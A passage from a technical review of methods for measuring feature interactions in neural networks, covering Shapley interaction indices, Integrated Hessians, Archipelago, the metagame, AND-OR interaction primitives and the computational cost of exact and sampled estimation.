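Chatbots usually sample their words, so efficiency can fail. When we add up the Shapley values, the value of every set except the empty and full ones appears with both plus and minus signs. These terms normally cancel, but not if we generate a new answer each time we need a set's value. The null-player axiom also becomes less useful. It still gives zero to a feature that never changes the measured score, but when answers are random, even an irrelevant sentence will usually appear to change the score.

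Naudot and colleagues restore the axioms by generating one answer per set and reusing it. This makes the calculation consistent within a run, but the answers are still random, so a second run would produce a different game with different scores.

Interactions are especially vulnerable to noise because they combine many outputs. A discrete derivative for k features adds and subtracts 2^k values of v. If each value has independent noise of the same size, the noise in the result is 2^(k/2) times as large, or 2 times for a pair and 32 times for a group of ten. Indices that average over many contexts reduce this noise, but a Möbius coefficient has only one context. Averaging several answers per mask also helps, but it requires more model calls.

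### What counts as one feature

Interactions can only occur between features, so how we divide the input determines which interactions we can find. In the film review, the best additive explanation that treats the three words as separate features has an R² of only 0.21. If we treat "never fails" as one feature, its interaction with "impress" is zero, and an additive explanation fits perfectly. If we group "fails" with "impress", the interaction between that phrase and "never" is 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 5.

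Merging words into one unit doesn't change the model, but it hides any interaction between those words, because the interaction becomes part of the unit's score. A model that behaves additively over sentences therefore may or may not combine the words within a sentence additively.

The choice of features also limits the order of interactions we need to consider. Kang and colleagues test whether their method finds groups of sentences that people marked as necessary for an answer. No question requires more than three sentences, so they compare the method with indices of order 3. If the features were words, the same evidence could involve dozens of them. *TokenShapley* (2025) also gives the amount of computation required as a reason ContextCite scores sentences and not tokens.

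A model's tokens are not always meaningful units. Singhvi and colleagues find that in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, the words of an idiom such as "break a leg" interact more than average, while the pieces of a single word interact less. They suggest that the pieces interact less because they are easy to predict from context. An average over all neighboring tokens would mix these two cases.

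For images, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues group adjacent patches into larger squares. Changing the number of squares from 12 to about 71 hardly affects how their overall score ranks the questions. But that score averages over the whole image, so its stability is only weak evidence that the interaction between two particular patches is also stable.

### What a careful study should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist for additive scores that includes the exact output, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the random seeds and the known ways the method can fail. If two methods disagree, they advise checking first that both use the same output and features, then that they remove features in the same way, and then how large the estimation errors are. A study of interactions should also provide:

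- a few examples of masked inputs, and the model's output when everything is removed
- its main interactions under at least two removal methods, one of which is not conditional
- the values of v behind each of those interactions, so that readers can recompute them on another scale
- the number of answers per mask if the model answers at random, and how much the scores vary between runs
- the results with neighboring features merged or split
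- the scores for a copy of the model with random weights, which should look clearly different

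## Interactions measured with gradients and targeted comparisons

All six indices use every mask of the input. Other ways to look for interactions take less computation. One uses the model's derivatives, which show how the effect of one input changes as another input changes. Another compares a few carefully chosen masks. However, the resulting scores do not always measure the same thing as the indices.

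### Applying Integrated Gradients twice

Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, gives each feature one score. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline b to its actual value x and adds up the effect of feature i along the way:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

The scores sum to f(x) − f(b). Each score is a differentiable function of the input, so Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply IG to the score of feature i to measure how much feature j contributes to it. They call this method Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the matrix of a function's second derivatives.

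To derive the formula for two different features, we first differentiate IG(i) with respect to xⱼ. At position t on the path, a change in xⱼ moves the input only t times as far, which adds a factor of t. We then integrate along a second path with position s, where xᵢ − bᵢ is only s times its full size. The result is

IH(i, j) = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (b + st(x − b)) ds dt.

IH(i, j) equals IH(j, i), so the total for a pair is twice IH(i, j). Feature i's own effect, IH(i, i), has an additional term with the first derivative.

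Suppose a network computes Owen's polynomial for the film review, −p − 2q + 2r + 4pq − 2pr − qr + 3pqr, and each input goes from 0 to 1. IG gives "never" its Shapley value of 1. The second derivative for "never" and "fails" is 4 + 3r, so IH is 4/4 + 3/9 = 1.33, and the pair's total is 2.67. The other pairs get −0.33 and 0.17, and the single words get −0.17, −0.92 and 1.58. All six scores sum to 3, as efficiency requires.

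Integrated Hessians also satisfies linearity and symmetry. If a feature interacts with no other, its own effect equals its IG score. The scores depend only on the function a network computes, not on how its layers compute it. Janizek and colleagues point out that an earlier method, Neural Interaction Detection, lacks this last property because it derives interactions from the weights of the first layer.

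The pair's 2.67 is well below its Möbius coefficient of 4. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show that Integrated Hessians assigns part of a pure interaction to the single features. For a product of two features, it assigns half of the effect to the pair and a quarter to each feature, even though neither feature has any effect alone. Their alternative, Sum of Powers, avoids this and extends to larger groups.

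### ReLU networks and a test on simulated data

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), whose graph is two straight lines. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bend, where it does not exist, so the formula would give zero for every interaction in a ReLU network. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU after training with SoftPlus, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as β grows. A lower β makes the integral easier to estimate but makes the network differ more from the original. They generally need fewer than 300 points on the path for the scores to sum to roughly the right total.

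To test Integrated Hessians, the researchers created data with ten independent features and a label that was a weighted sum of 20 pair interactions, such as products or maxima. A network learned the label almost perfectly. They then took the interactions each method ranked highest, replaced them with noise, retrained the network, and measured how quickly its error rose. Integrated Hessians beat all the simpler methods on five kinds of interaction and matched sampled versions of SII and STI. With 500 features, the sampled SII would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 inputs, so they didn't finish that run.

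This is good evidence that the method ranks pairs correctly when the features are continuous and no interaction involves more than two features. It does not test whether the sizes of the scores are accurate, and the data contained no larger interactions that could have distorted the scores.

### Archipelago: two contexts per pair

*How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) presents Archipelago, a method that doesn't use gradients. It first runs a detector called ArchDetect, which computes each pair's discrete derivative in only two contexts, one with every other feature present and one with every other feature absent. ArchDetect then squares the two values and averages the squares to get the pair's score. The score is (7² + 4²)/2 = 32.5 for "never" and "fails", and 2.5 for each of the other two pairs.

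Squaring prevents positive and negative interactions from canceling, but it also removes the sign. Using two contexts assumes that features from the real input do not form large interactions with blanks, which can fail. For example, in a majority vote among five features, every pair has a discrete derivative of zero in both contexts, so ArchDetect finds no interactions.

The next step is to keep the highest-scoring pairs and merge any that share a feature, so the groups do not overlap. ArchAttribute then scores each group as the output with only that group present minus the output with everything removed. If we keep only the top pair in the film review, "never fails" scores 1 and "impress" scores 2, which sum to 3. The sum is guaranteed to be right only if the groups do not interact.

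Merging can recover large groups from pairs. In the game that needs all four facts, every pair interacts when the other two facts are present, so ArchDetect puts all four in one group. ArchAttribute then gives that group the full score of 1. But a model with six separate pair interactions among four features would produce the same group.

Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect on four artificial functions of 40 features. They scored how well each method ranked interacting pairs of features above non-interacting ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ArchDetect scored 1 on all four functions. SII and STI also scored 1 on a sum of products, but only 0.50 and 0.55 on a function with two overlapping ANDs of 20 features each.

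The test functions suit ArchDetect's two contexts. Two features in an AND of 20 interact only when the other 18 are present. Random masks almost never keep all 18, but ArchDetect always checks that case. An exact SII would rank these pairs perfectly, so the estimated SII's score of 0.50 presumably comes from too few samples.

### A dispute about what to measure

Tsang and colleagues also claimed that Integrated Hessians and STI are hard to interpret. Both methods give positive scores to pairs of negative adjectives in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". ArchAttribute gives such a pair a negative score, which matches how a reader feels about the words. On phrases from film reviews, ArchAttribute's most extreme scores correlated at 0.84 with human sentiment ratings, compared with 0.29 for STI and 0.13 for Integrated Hessians.

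Janizek and colleagues replied that the comparison is faulty because ArchAttribute doesn't measure interaction. If a group does not interact with anything outside it, it adds the same amount in every context. ArchAttribute's score is then the group's total effect, which equals the Shapley value of the whole group treated as one player.

They are right. If "bad" and "awful" each lower the rating by 2 but together lower it by 3, their total effect is −3, while their interaction is +1 because the separate effects sum to −4. Human ratings of a phrase describe its total effect, so a low correlation with them doesn't count against an interaction score. A reader may still want ArchAttribute, but its name should not suggest that it measures non-additivity.

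### What followed

Newer papers mostly try to improve on these two methods. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) extends Integrated Hessians to triples and larger groups by applying Integrated Gradients repeatedly. *SmoothHess* (2023) obtains second derivatives from ReLU networks by averaging over random noise around the input instead of replacing the activation function.

Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, combine ideas from both predecessors to explain image classifiers. They use the Hessian to find interacting pixels and merge these into larger sets, mostly within the same region of the image. They found that SoftPlus produced noisy interactions, so they use a different smooth function. They don't score the sets with the Hessian, because second derivatives vanish where the output has leveled off. Their score adds up absolute effects over subsets, without the alternating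 signs of a Möbius coefficient, so it measures a set's overall influence but cannot show that one part of an image suppresses another.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) applies second derivatives to language models, but uses them to improve the scores of individual tokens rather than to measure interactions. It takes about 1.4 times as long as ordinary attribution methods. A low-rank approximation of the Hessian cuts the run time by nearly 27% and lowers its faithfulness score only from 0.61 to 0.59.

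*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measures interactions in tables of numbers. It divides each feature's range into bins and, for each pair of features, fits a grid of interaction values to the model's predictions. The grid shows where in the data the two features interact, while the other methods explain one prediction at a time. ORACLE recovered known interactions more accurately than sampled Shapley methods on small and medium-sized tables, but Kim and colleagues found it less suitable for images and text, whose features do not fit naturally into a grid.

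### How one feature changes another's score

Half of an STI pair score is the amount by which one feature changes the other's Shapley value. The "metagame" of Baniecki and colleagues measures how much one feature changes another's score under any attribution method that can run on masked inputs. The meta-attribution from j to i is the Shapley value of j in a game among the features other than i, where the value of a set S is the score of i when the model receives only i and the features in S.

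Meta-attributions are the same in both directions when the starting scores are Shapley values, but they can differ with other starting methods. The table shows the scores for f = x₁ + x₁x₂² with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. "Gradient × input" multiplies each input by the derivative of f with respect to that input.

| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | x₂ to x₁ | x₁ to x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
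| Integrated Hessians | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 2 |
| Metagame on Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Metagame on IG | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Metagame on gradient × input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Integrated Hessians gives x₂ alone a score of 0.44, although x₂ has no effect without x₁. The metagame avoids this by keeping feature i in place, while Integrated Hessians moves both features from the baseline.

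The asymmetry between the two directions comes from how IG divides credit for a square, so it is not evidence that x₁ influences x₂ inside the model more than x₂ influences x₁. Replacing x₂² with x₂ would not change the output under any mask, but the metagame on IG would then give 0.5 in both directions.

Baniecki and colleagues applied the metagame to Gemma 3, a family of language models, with starting scores from AttnLRP, a method that traces the output back through the network's layers. In a radiology report, "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", while "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". A symmetric index would have to combine these opposite effects into one number. The evidence comes from only 21 prompts, with word pairs that the researchers labeled themselves, and they describe it as a qualitative showcase.

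Their test on image-caption models such as CLIP is stronger. They arranged four pictures in a grid and measured how much of each explanation linked an object's name to the correct picture. Ordinary attribution methods give one map for the whole caption, so they cannot match words to pictures. When the caption named all four objects, these methods scored 0.25 on CLIP, the same as chance, and the metagame raised this to between 0.84 and 0.90. Existing pair methods are a fairer comparison, and the better of them scored 0.86 on CLIP. On the larger MetaCLIP-2, the best metagame version only tied with that method at 0.86.

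The third experiment used FLUX.1, an image generator, to locate objects in images. On one dataset, the metagame raised pixel accuracy from 61% to 80% for images with several objects. This improvement came from averaging each object's score over different sets of named objects, so it doesn't test the directed scores.

### Access, cost and the question answered

| Method | Needs the weights? | Computation for n features | Largest group | What the score measures |
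|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-based indices | No | 2^n outputs if exact | Any size | Non-additivity, averaged over masks |
| Integrated Hessians | Yes | Second derivatives, usually at fewer than 300 points | Pairs | Non-additivity along a path from the baseline |
| ArchDetect | No | At most n² + n + 2 outputs | Pairs, which it then merges | Non-additivity in the emptiest and fullest contexts |
| ArchAttribute | No | One output per group, plus the baseline | Any size | A group's total effect |
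| Metagame | Depends on the starting method | One attribution per mask | Pairs | How much one feature changes another's score |

ArchDetect needs about 10,100 outputs for 100 features, far fewer than 2^100 but still a lot for a large language model. Integrated Hessians can compute all pairs in parallel on a graphics processor, but second derivatives are awkward to compute in current transformers. *The Standardization Trap* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, notes that the fast attention code in common software does not support second derivatives. To compute exact Hessians, it had to use a different implementation of attention and check separately that the change did not alter the derivatives.

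Text poses a further problem for gradients, because a word is either present or absent. Janizek and colleagues start from the embedding of a padding token and move toward the embedding of each real word, so most points on the path match no text. The network's behavior at these points affects the score. For example, x₁x₂ and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) both act as an AND when each input is 0 or 1, so every mask-based index gives them identical scores. Integrated Hessians gives the pair 0.5 for the first function and about 0.35 for the second, with ReLU replaced by a close SoftPlus approximation. It is therefore better to predict the effect of deleting two sentences from a prompt by deleting them and comparing the outputs.

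## Whether a network's behavior reduces to a few interactions

The methods described so far score interactions without assuming how many of them matter. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University goes further and claims that, for most inputs, a short list of AND and OR terms reproduces a trained network's output under every mask. The group regards these terms as the network's "primitive inference patterns". If the claim is right, an explanation could be both complete and short enough to read.

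### The AND-OR model

The group describes a network's behavior on one input with the model

h(T) = b + Σ a(S) · [T contains all of S] + Σ o(S) · [T contains at least one member of S]

where T is the set of features the mask keeps and b is the output with everything removed. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights a(S) and o(S) are the AND and OR effects of the group S.

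To find the weights, we split the value function into two parts, v(T)/2 + γ(T) and v(T)/2 − γ(T), where γ(T) is an adjustable number for each mask T. The AND effects are the Möbius coefficients of the first part, and the OR effects are the OR coefficients of the second. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* that h then matches v on all 2^n masks for any choice of γ. This "universal matching" theorem holds because AND terms alone can express any function, and so can OR terms alone.

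The model has nearly twice as many weights as outputs to match, so infinitely many lists fit perfectly. The group chooses the list with the smallest total of absolute effects, Σ |a(S)| + |o(S)|, which is the same penalty LASSO uses.

For the film review, AND terms alone need seven effects with a total size of 15, and OR terms alone need seven with a total of 23. The best mixture has five effects with a total of 9:

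| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| "never" or "fails" | −3 |
| "never" or "impress" | 1 |
| any of the three words | 1 |
| "never" and "fails" | 2 |
| all three words | 2 |

"Fails to impress" triggers the three OR terms, so its score is −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, as it should be. Some of the list is intuitive, since either negative word lowers the rating and the two together raise it again. But it is hard to see why a classifier would have a rule that rewards "never" or "impress", and that term is in the list because it makes the total smaller.

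### Why the list should be short

The matching theorem is equally true of a table of random numbers, so we can learn nothing about neural networks from it. The group's claim therefore depends entirely on sparsity, meaning that only a few effects are far from zero.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove a sparsity theorem for AND terms. Let ū(m) be the average of v(T) − v(∅) over all masks that keep m features. The theorem assumes that:

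- groups above some maximum size have no effect
- ū(m) never falls as m increases
- ū(m) does not collapse when we remove features, so that ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ < m, for some constant p.

The number of groups of size k with an effect larger than τ then has an upper bound that grows roughly as n^(p+δ) / (τ|η|). Here δ is a correction term, and η is the share of the size-k groups' effects that remains after positive and negative effects cancel.

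A random mask that keeps m features contains a given group of k features with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k), so ū(m) depends only on the total effect of the groups of each size. The proof's conditions on these averages therefore limit only the totals. If the effects of groups of one size mostly have the same sign, a limited total means that only a few can be large, but many more can be large if positive and negative effects cancel.

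Ren and colleagues tested the theorem on 1,000 sentences with three language models, using ten words from each sentence as features. Between 84.5% and 89.9% of the sentences met the second condition. On average, 29 to 51 of the 1,024 possible effects were larger than 5% of the largest one, while the theorem's upper bound was 184 to 293. Sentences that failed the condition had somewhat more effects above that threshold, averaging 43 to 80. The researchers set the maximum group size at nine words, so the first condition excluded only the group of all ten.

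A later paper from the group, *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024), noted that nobody had proved sparsity for AND and OR terms together. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, now offer a bound for this case. Their two conditions are that the average output rises with the number of features kept, and that it rises smoothly. Smoothness means that the change from one step to the next differs by at most C/n, for some constant C. The number of effects larger than a tolerance ε is then at most

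U = M / (ηε)

where M is the smallest sum of absolute totals, one for each group size and type, that reproduces the average outputs to within ε. If the output runs from 0 to 1, M cannot be much below 1. With the 2% tolerance used in the experiments and the average η for language models, 0.376, the bound is at least about 130.

The theorem's weak point is η. The two conditions concern only n + 1 averages, but v has 2^n values. With ten features, for example, 252 masks keep exactly five of them. We could add random amounts that sum to zero to those 252 outputs, and the function would no longer have a short description. Every average would stay the same, and only η would change. Zhang, Ren and Lou measure η from the interactions they extract rather than deriving it from their conditions. It exceeded 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs to language models and 86.9% of inputs to image classifiers. The theorem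 therefore explains the short list of interactions by their limited cancellation, which is itself only an observed regularity.

The conditions are not necessary for sparsity either. If an answer requires four facts, the average outputs are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. No value of p satisfies Ren and colleagues' third condition, yet a single AND term describes the function. The film review example also fails this condition, because its averages are 0, −0.33, −0.33 and 3. So the theory is least helpful for negation and for answers that combine several facts, which are the main reasons to look beyond additive scores.

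### How short the lists are in practice

In August 2026, Zhang, Ren and Lou reported tests on image classifiers, a classifier of 3D shapes, and language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The features were ten patches per image, nine labeled parts per shape, and ten words or phrases per prompt. The average number of salient effects (those above the tolerance) ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 depending on the model, out of 2,048 possible effects for images and text and 1,024 for shapes. The 100 largest effects and an adjusted constant reproduced the outputs under all masks with an R² of 0.997.

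The extraction step favors short lists, as the researchers acknowledge, but that alone cannot explain such a close fit. If the 1,024 outputs for ten features were random, writing them as a sum of parity functions and keeping the 100 largest terms would give an R² of only about 0.43. The networks' outputs clearly have a simpler structure than random ones.

It is less clear that AND and OR terms are the right way to describe this structure. For ten features, a fit with a constant, all single features and all pairs needs only 56 numbers. If that fit also came close to 0.997, the result would mainly show that these networks have few large high-order interactions, and many other sets of terms would work. A list of 79 effects for ten words is also rather long for a human reader.

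The choice of features matters even more. The researchers picked the words and phrases by hand, and for images they chose the patches with the strongest internal activation. They never masked the rest of the input. Masking the chosen words may change little if the remaining words also support the answer, and the list cannot include interactions with those remaining words. The experiments therefore describe how a network responds to ten selected parts of an input, not to the whole input. Kang, Butler and their colleagues, who are outside Zhang's group, also rely on sparsity to explain much longer inputs, but they use Fourier terms.

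### Whether the same list comes back

If the terms are a network's own inference patterns, extracting them twice from the same network and input should give the same list. Chen and colleagues tested this on BERT with a sentence from a film-review dataset, starting the search from two different sets of γ values. They kept the 100 largest effects of each type, and the two lists overlapped by only 21%.

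They blame local minima, which are solutions that no nearby solution improves on. But the total being minimized is a convex function of γ, so every local minimum is also a global one. Either many different lists tie for the smallest total, in which case we have no reason to treat one of them as the network's real patterns, or the search stopped too early, in which case a better optimizer would solve the problem.

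Chen and colleagues propose extracting lists of interactions from several networks at once. For each group of features, their method mainly penalizes the largest effect across the networks. Once a group is on one network's list, including it on the others adds little penalty. This increases the overlap between the lists, but because the method favors overlap, it is weak evidence that the networks agree.

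*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairer test that minimizes the total for each model separately. The researchers compared pairs of language models on 20 prompts from each of two datasets, with ten words per prompt as features. Both models had to predict the same next token, chosen because it ranked high in both. An interaction counted as shared if the same group of words appeared in both models' lists with the same type and sign. Only 2 to 22 interactions per prediction were shared, while 58 to 78 were not, but the shared ones had larger effects. Among newer models, the shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the prediction score.

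That percentage compares net totals, which favors the shared interactions. Suppose they add 3 to the score, while the others add 10 and subtract 9. The shared interactions' percentage is then 75%, although the absolute effects of the others are about six times as large. The others' effects largely cancel on the full prompt, but if we remove a few words, some of them disappear and the rest may no longer cancel.

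Zhang, Ren and Lou also compared two pairs of language models and found the most agreement for single words and pairs of words. A single word's effect is not really an interaction, and additive scores could also show that two models respond to the same words. Small groups are also more likely to match by chance, because ten words form only ten groups of one but 252 groups of five.

The evidence for transfer between inputs is stronger. For 50 photos of people with glasses, divided into nine parts such as the nose and the left eye, a dictionary of the 100 most common interactions covered 83.0% of the salient ones in an average photo. For 100 motorbike shapes, the figure was 68.7%. A random dictionary of that size would cover about 10%. Zhang, Ren and Lou see this as a sign that interactions capture real knowledge. It at least shows that the lists are not arbitrary. But the result may not carry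 over to text, because two prompts may have no words in common, whereas a nose is the same feature in every photo.

### Larger groups and overfitting

The group also uses interactions to study generalization, a network's ability to handle new data. Zhang, Ren and Lou trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a dataset and checked which of the first network's interactions also appeared in the second. Measured by total effect, more than 70% of the first-order interactions reappeared, but only about 33% of the sixth-order ones. During training, the network first strengthened low-order interactions and weakened higher-order ones. The higher-order ones strengthened again once the network began to overfit, fitting the training data increasingly well without improving on new data.

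In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline with order when they compared training and test data in four networks. They also found that networks with different lower-layer parameters overfit almost entirely different examples, even when they perform equally well. This makes it unlikely that all good networks converge on one list of interactions for every input.

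Part of the decline may come from measurement noise. Noise in the outputs becomes 8 times as large in an AND effect for six features, but only 1.4 times as large in one for a single feature. Interactions among many features would therefore look less repeatable even if networks used them as consistently as interactions among a few. A high-order interaction also isn't necessarily a sign of overfitting, because an answer that really depends on six facts would produce one too.

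### Prompt wording and fine-tuning

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how interactions change when a prompt's format changes but its meaning does not. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. The features were the words of the question and the answer options. For each salient interaction, they divided the change in its effect between two formats by the average size of the two effects. The result is 0 if the effect stays the same and 2 if its sign flips.

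The models' average scores ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. An effect that kept its sign but became 4.5 times as large would score 1.27. When the answer changed, about half of the salient interactions switched sign, and at most 7% kept their sign and roughly their size. Most salient interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Larger models, fine-tuned models and prompts with worked examples had lower scores, mainly because their low-order interactions were more stable.

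Qin and colleagues conclude that comparing answers misses a hidden instability in the models. Alternatively, the extraction itself may be unstable, as it was when Chen and colleagues ran it twice on one sentence. To tell these apart, we would need to repeat the extraction on an unchanged prompt and subtract that variation. The differences between models are more informative than the absolute scores, since models that answer more consistently have lower scores. But if most of the salient terms change when "Answers" becomes "ANSWERS" and the model still gives the same answer, it is hard to regard each term as a basic step in the model's reasoning.

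Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, tracked interactions during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model further on example answers. They fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on data about emotions, law and general instructions. Most of the interactions that disappeared were gone within about the first 1,000 steps. These tended to involve many words, their positive and negative effects canceled, and almost none of them appeared in a second model. The surviving interactions were mostly small, and in most cases more than half of them, measured by total effect, also appeared in the second model. Later training mainly added large interactions that canceled each other, while the gap between training and test error widened.

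The researchers infer that fine-tuning briefly removes noise and then overfits, so it should stop early. The widening error gap supports the claim about overfitting. The evidence for noise removal is weaker, because an interaction counted as preserved only if it appeared in the list at every checkpoint. This rule selects interactions that are easy to measure repeatedly, which are usually the small ones. The same pattern could therefore appear even if fine-tuning did not specifically target noise.

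None of these studies of language models is an independent replication. Quanshi Zhang is an author of all of them except the one on prompt formats. That study's corresponding author, Wen Shen, worked with him on the 2023 sparsity proof.

### A short description of behavior is not a mechanism

A lookup table of a network's 1,024 outputs for one prompt would have the same AND and OR terms as the network, although it does no reasoning. Two networks with the same terms could also reach their outputs in different ways. An accurate list of terms limits the possible explanations of a network's behavior, but identifying the correct one requires evidence from inside the network.

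Zhang, Ren and Lou partly accept this. They write that AND and OR terms are only one possible representation and that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function" the network computes. They also suggest that interactions may be more fundamental than individual neurons, because interactions transfer between models and inputs while neurons do not. But this transfer can equally come from the task, since any two competent classifiers should respond to the glasses in a photo of someone wearing them, however their layers process the image.

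A direct test would use a network whose internal computation we already know, such as one built by hand to follow fixed rules. We could justifiably call the extracted terms inference patterns if the extraction recovered those rules from different starting points, but did not recover them from a network that produced the same outputs by other means. A method that relies only on masking cannot pass the second part of this test, because networks with identical outputs under every mask have identical value functions.

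## The cost of exact and sampled computation

Quanshi Zhang's group used nine or ten features per input, so testing every mask took at most 1,024 model calls. Each additional feature doubles the number of calls. Limiting the interaction order makes the number of scores grow more slowly, but for long inputs that number also becomes a problem.

| Features | Masks | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
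| 5 | 32 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 91 | 364 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 300 | 2,300 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

At 10 milliseconds per model call, trying every mask takes about three hours for 20 features and almost four days for 25, the number at which Thies and colleagues stop. An explanation of 20 features up to order 3 has 1,350 scores, which a computer can store easily but few people would read in full. With 1,000 features, there would be about 166 million triples, too many to manage even if model calls took no time.

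### An agent with five optional parts

Exact computation is easy when there are few players. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five parts of a language-model agent's prompt: instructions for planning, tool use, memory, step-by-step reasoning and reflection on its own work. The test used 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents. The value v of a combination is its average F1 score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

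With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, tool use alone scored 0.284, the best of the 32 combinations, and all five parts together scored 0.210. Over ten random seeds, the averages were 0.233 and 0.177. On math problems, the best combination was tool use, reasoning and reflection, which got 43% correct, compared with 24% for all five parts. In the paper's table, adding reflection to tool use raises accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding reasoning raises it to 43%, so adding one part at a time can reach this combination, although Liu says it would miss it. The penalty for using all five parts was smaller in a larger Llama model and disappeared in Claude Haiku 4.5.

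The exact Shapley values on HotpotQA are 0.177 for tool use, 0.028 for reasoning, 0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. An additive fit has an R² of 0.916. Adding pairwise terms raises R² to 0.937 but worsens predictions for left-out combinations, so Liu concludes that the parts combine mostly additively.

That conclusion depends heavily on tool use, which by itself accounts for 86% of the variation. An agent without tool use also lacks the command for submitting an answer, and no combination without it scores above 0.099. The separate effects of the other four parts explain only about 39% of the remaining variation, so interactions may still matter when deciding which of them to add to tool use.

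Liu also reports a Möbius coefficient of 0.175 for tool use, reasoning and reflection and calls it the largest interaction in the data, although the same table gives −0.177, slightly larger in magnitude, for those three parts plus memory. The triple's 95% confidence interval, from one seed, is 0.004 to 0.352. In that run, reasoning and reflection interact by 0.126 when tool use is present, but by only 0.045 in the ten-seed averages. Trying every combination removes the error from sampling masks but not the noise in v, so Liu is right to call the result exploratory.

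### Models with a usable structure

We can sometimes get exact scores for larger inputs by looking inside the model. A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds a fixed output. With a fixed baseline, we can list the features that we must keep (R) and the features that we must remove (L) for the input to reach a given leaf. The leaf contributes nothing to the SII score of a group S unless every member of S is on one of these lists. If they all are, a leaf with output c contributes

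c · (−1)^u / [(a + b + 1) · C(a + b, a)]

where u is the number of members of S in L, and a and b are the numbers of other features in R and L.

Suppose a leaf has an output of 1, and the input reaches it if we keep "never" and "fails" but remove "impress". The leaf adds 1/2 to the score of "never" and "fails", which is the average of their interaction without "impress" (1) and with it (0). Adding up the contributions of all the leaves gives the exact score, and the amount of computation depends on the size of the tree instead of on 2^n. Others had derived this formula for SII, and Thies and colleagues extend it to ten indices, including STI, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf. They use it to compute exact pair scores for tree models with up to 1,776 features. Their ProxySHAP method applies the same calculation to trees that imitate other models.

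Some graph neural networks allow a similar shortcut. If a molecule classifier has two layers, the result for each atom depends only on atoms at most two bonds away. If the classifier then just adds up these results, a group of atoms can have a nonzero Möbius coefficient only if it fits inside one of these neighborhoods. GraphSHAP-IQ, the method from *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, uses this shortcut. Thies and colleagues apply it to molecules with 35 features and therefore 34 billion masks.

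*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) covers models that multiply and sum small arrays of numbers and whose output is linear in each feature's input. For these models, we can compute the discrete derivative for a group of k features with one evaluation instead of the usual 2^k by replacing the input of each feature in the group with the difference between its "present" and "absent" versions. For arrays of a fixed size, the total work grows about as fast as n², where n is the number of features.

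### Why no shortcut works for every model

Computing Shapley values is hard even for simple games. In a weighted majority game, each player has some number of votes, and a group wins if its votes reach a quota. A single artificial neuron with a yes-or-no output can represent such a game. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) reviews proofs that calculating Shapley or Banzhaf values for these games is #P-complete, which means as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Even approximating the Shapley values within a constant factor is intractable unless P = NP. However, the computation is only hard when the vote counts are large. With n players and a quota of q, a known algorithm finds all the Shapley values in about n²q steps.

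*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves a similar hardness result for recurrent networks with ReLU units, even when the features are independent. Computing all the SII scores is at least as hard, because the scores for single features are the Shapley values.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) uses two games to explain why exact computation is hard. The first game is worth zero for every mask, and the second is worth zero for every mask but one. Only the second has any nonzero Shapley values, but if all we can do is call the model, we may have to try all 2^n masks to tell the games apart. Sampling methods avoid this by accepting a small absolute error, so they may miss an effect that appears under only a few masks.

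### SHAP-IQ: one output for every score

An older way to estimate SII puts the features in random order and measures the interaction of each group whose members are adjacent. With 14 features, one order updates the estimates for only 13 of the 91 pairs and 12 of the 364 triples.

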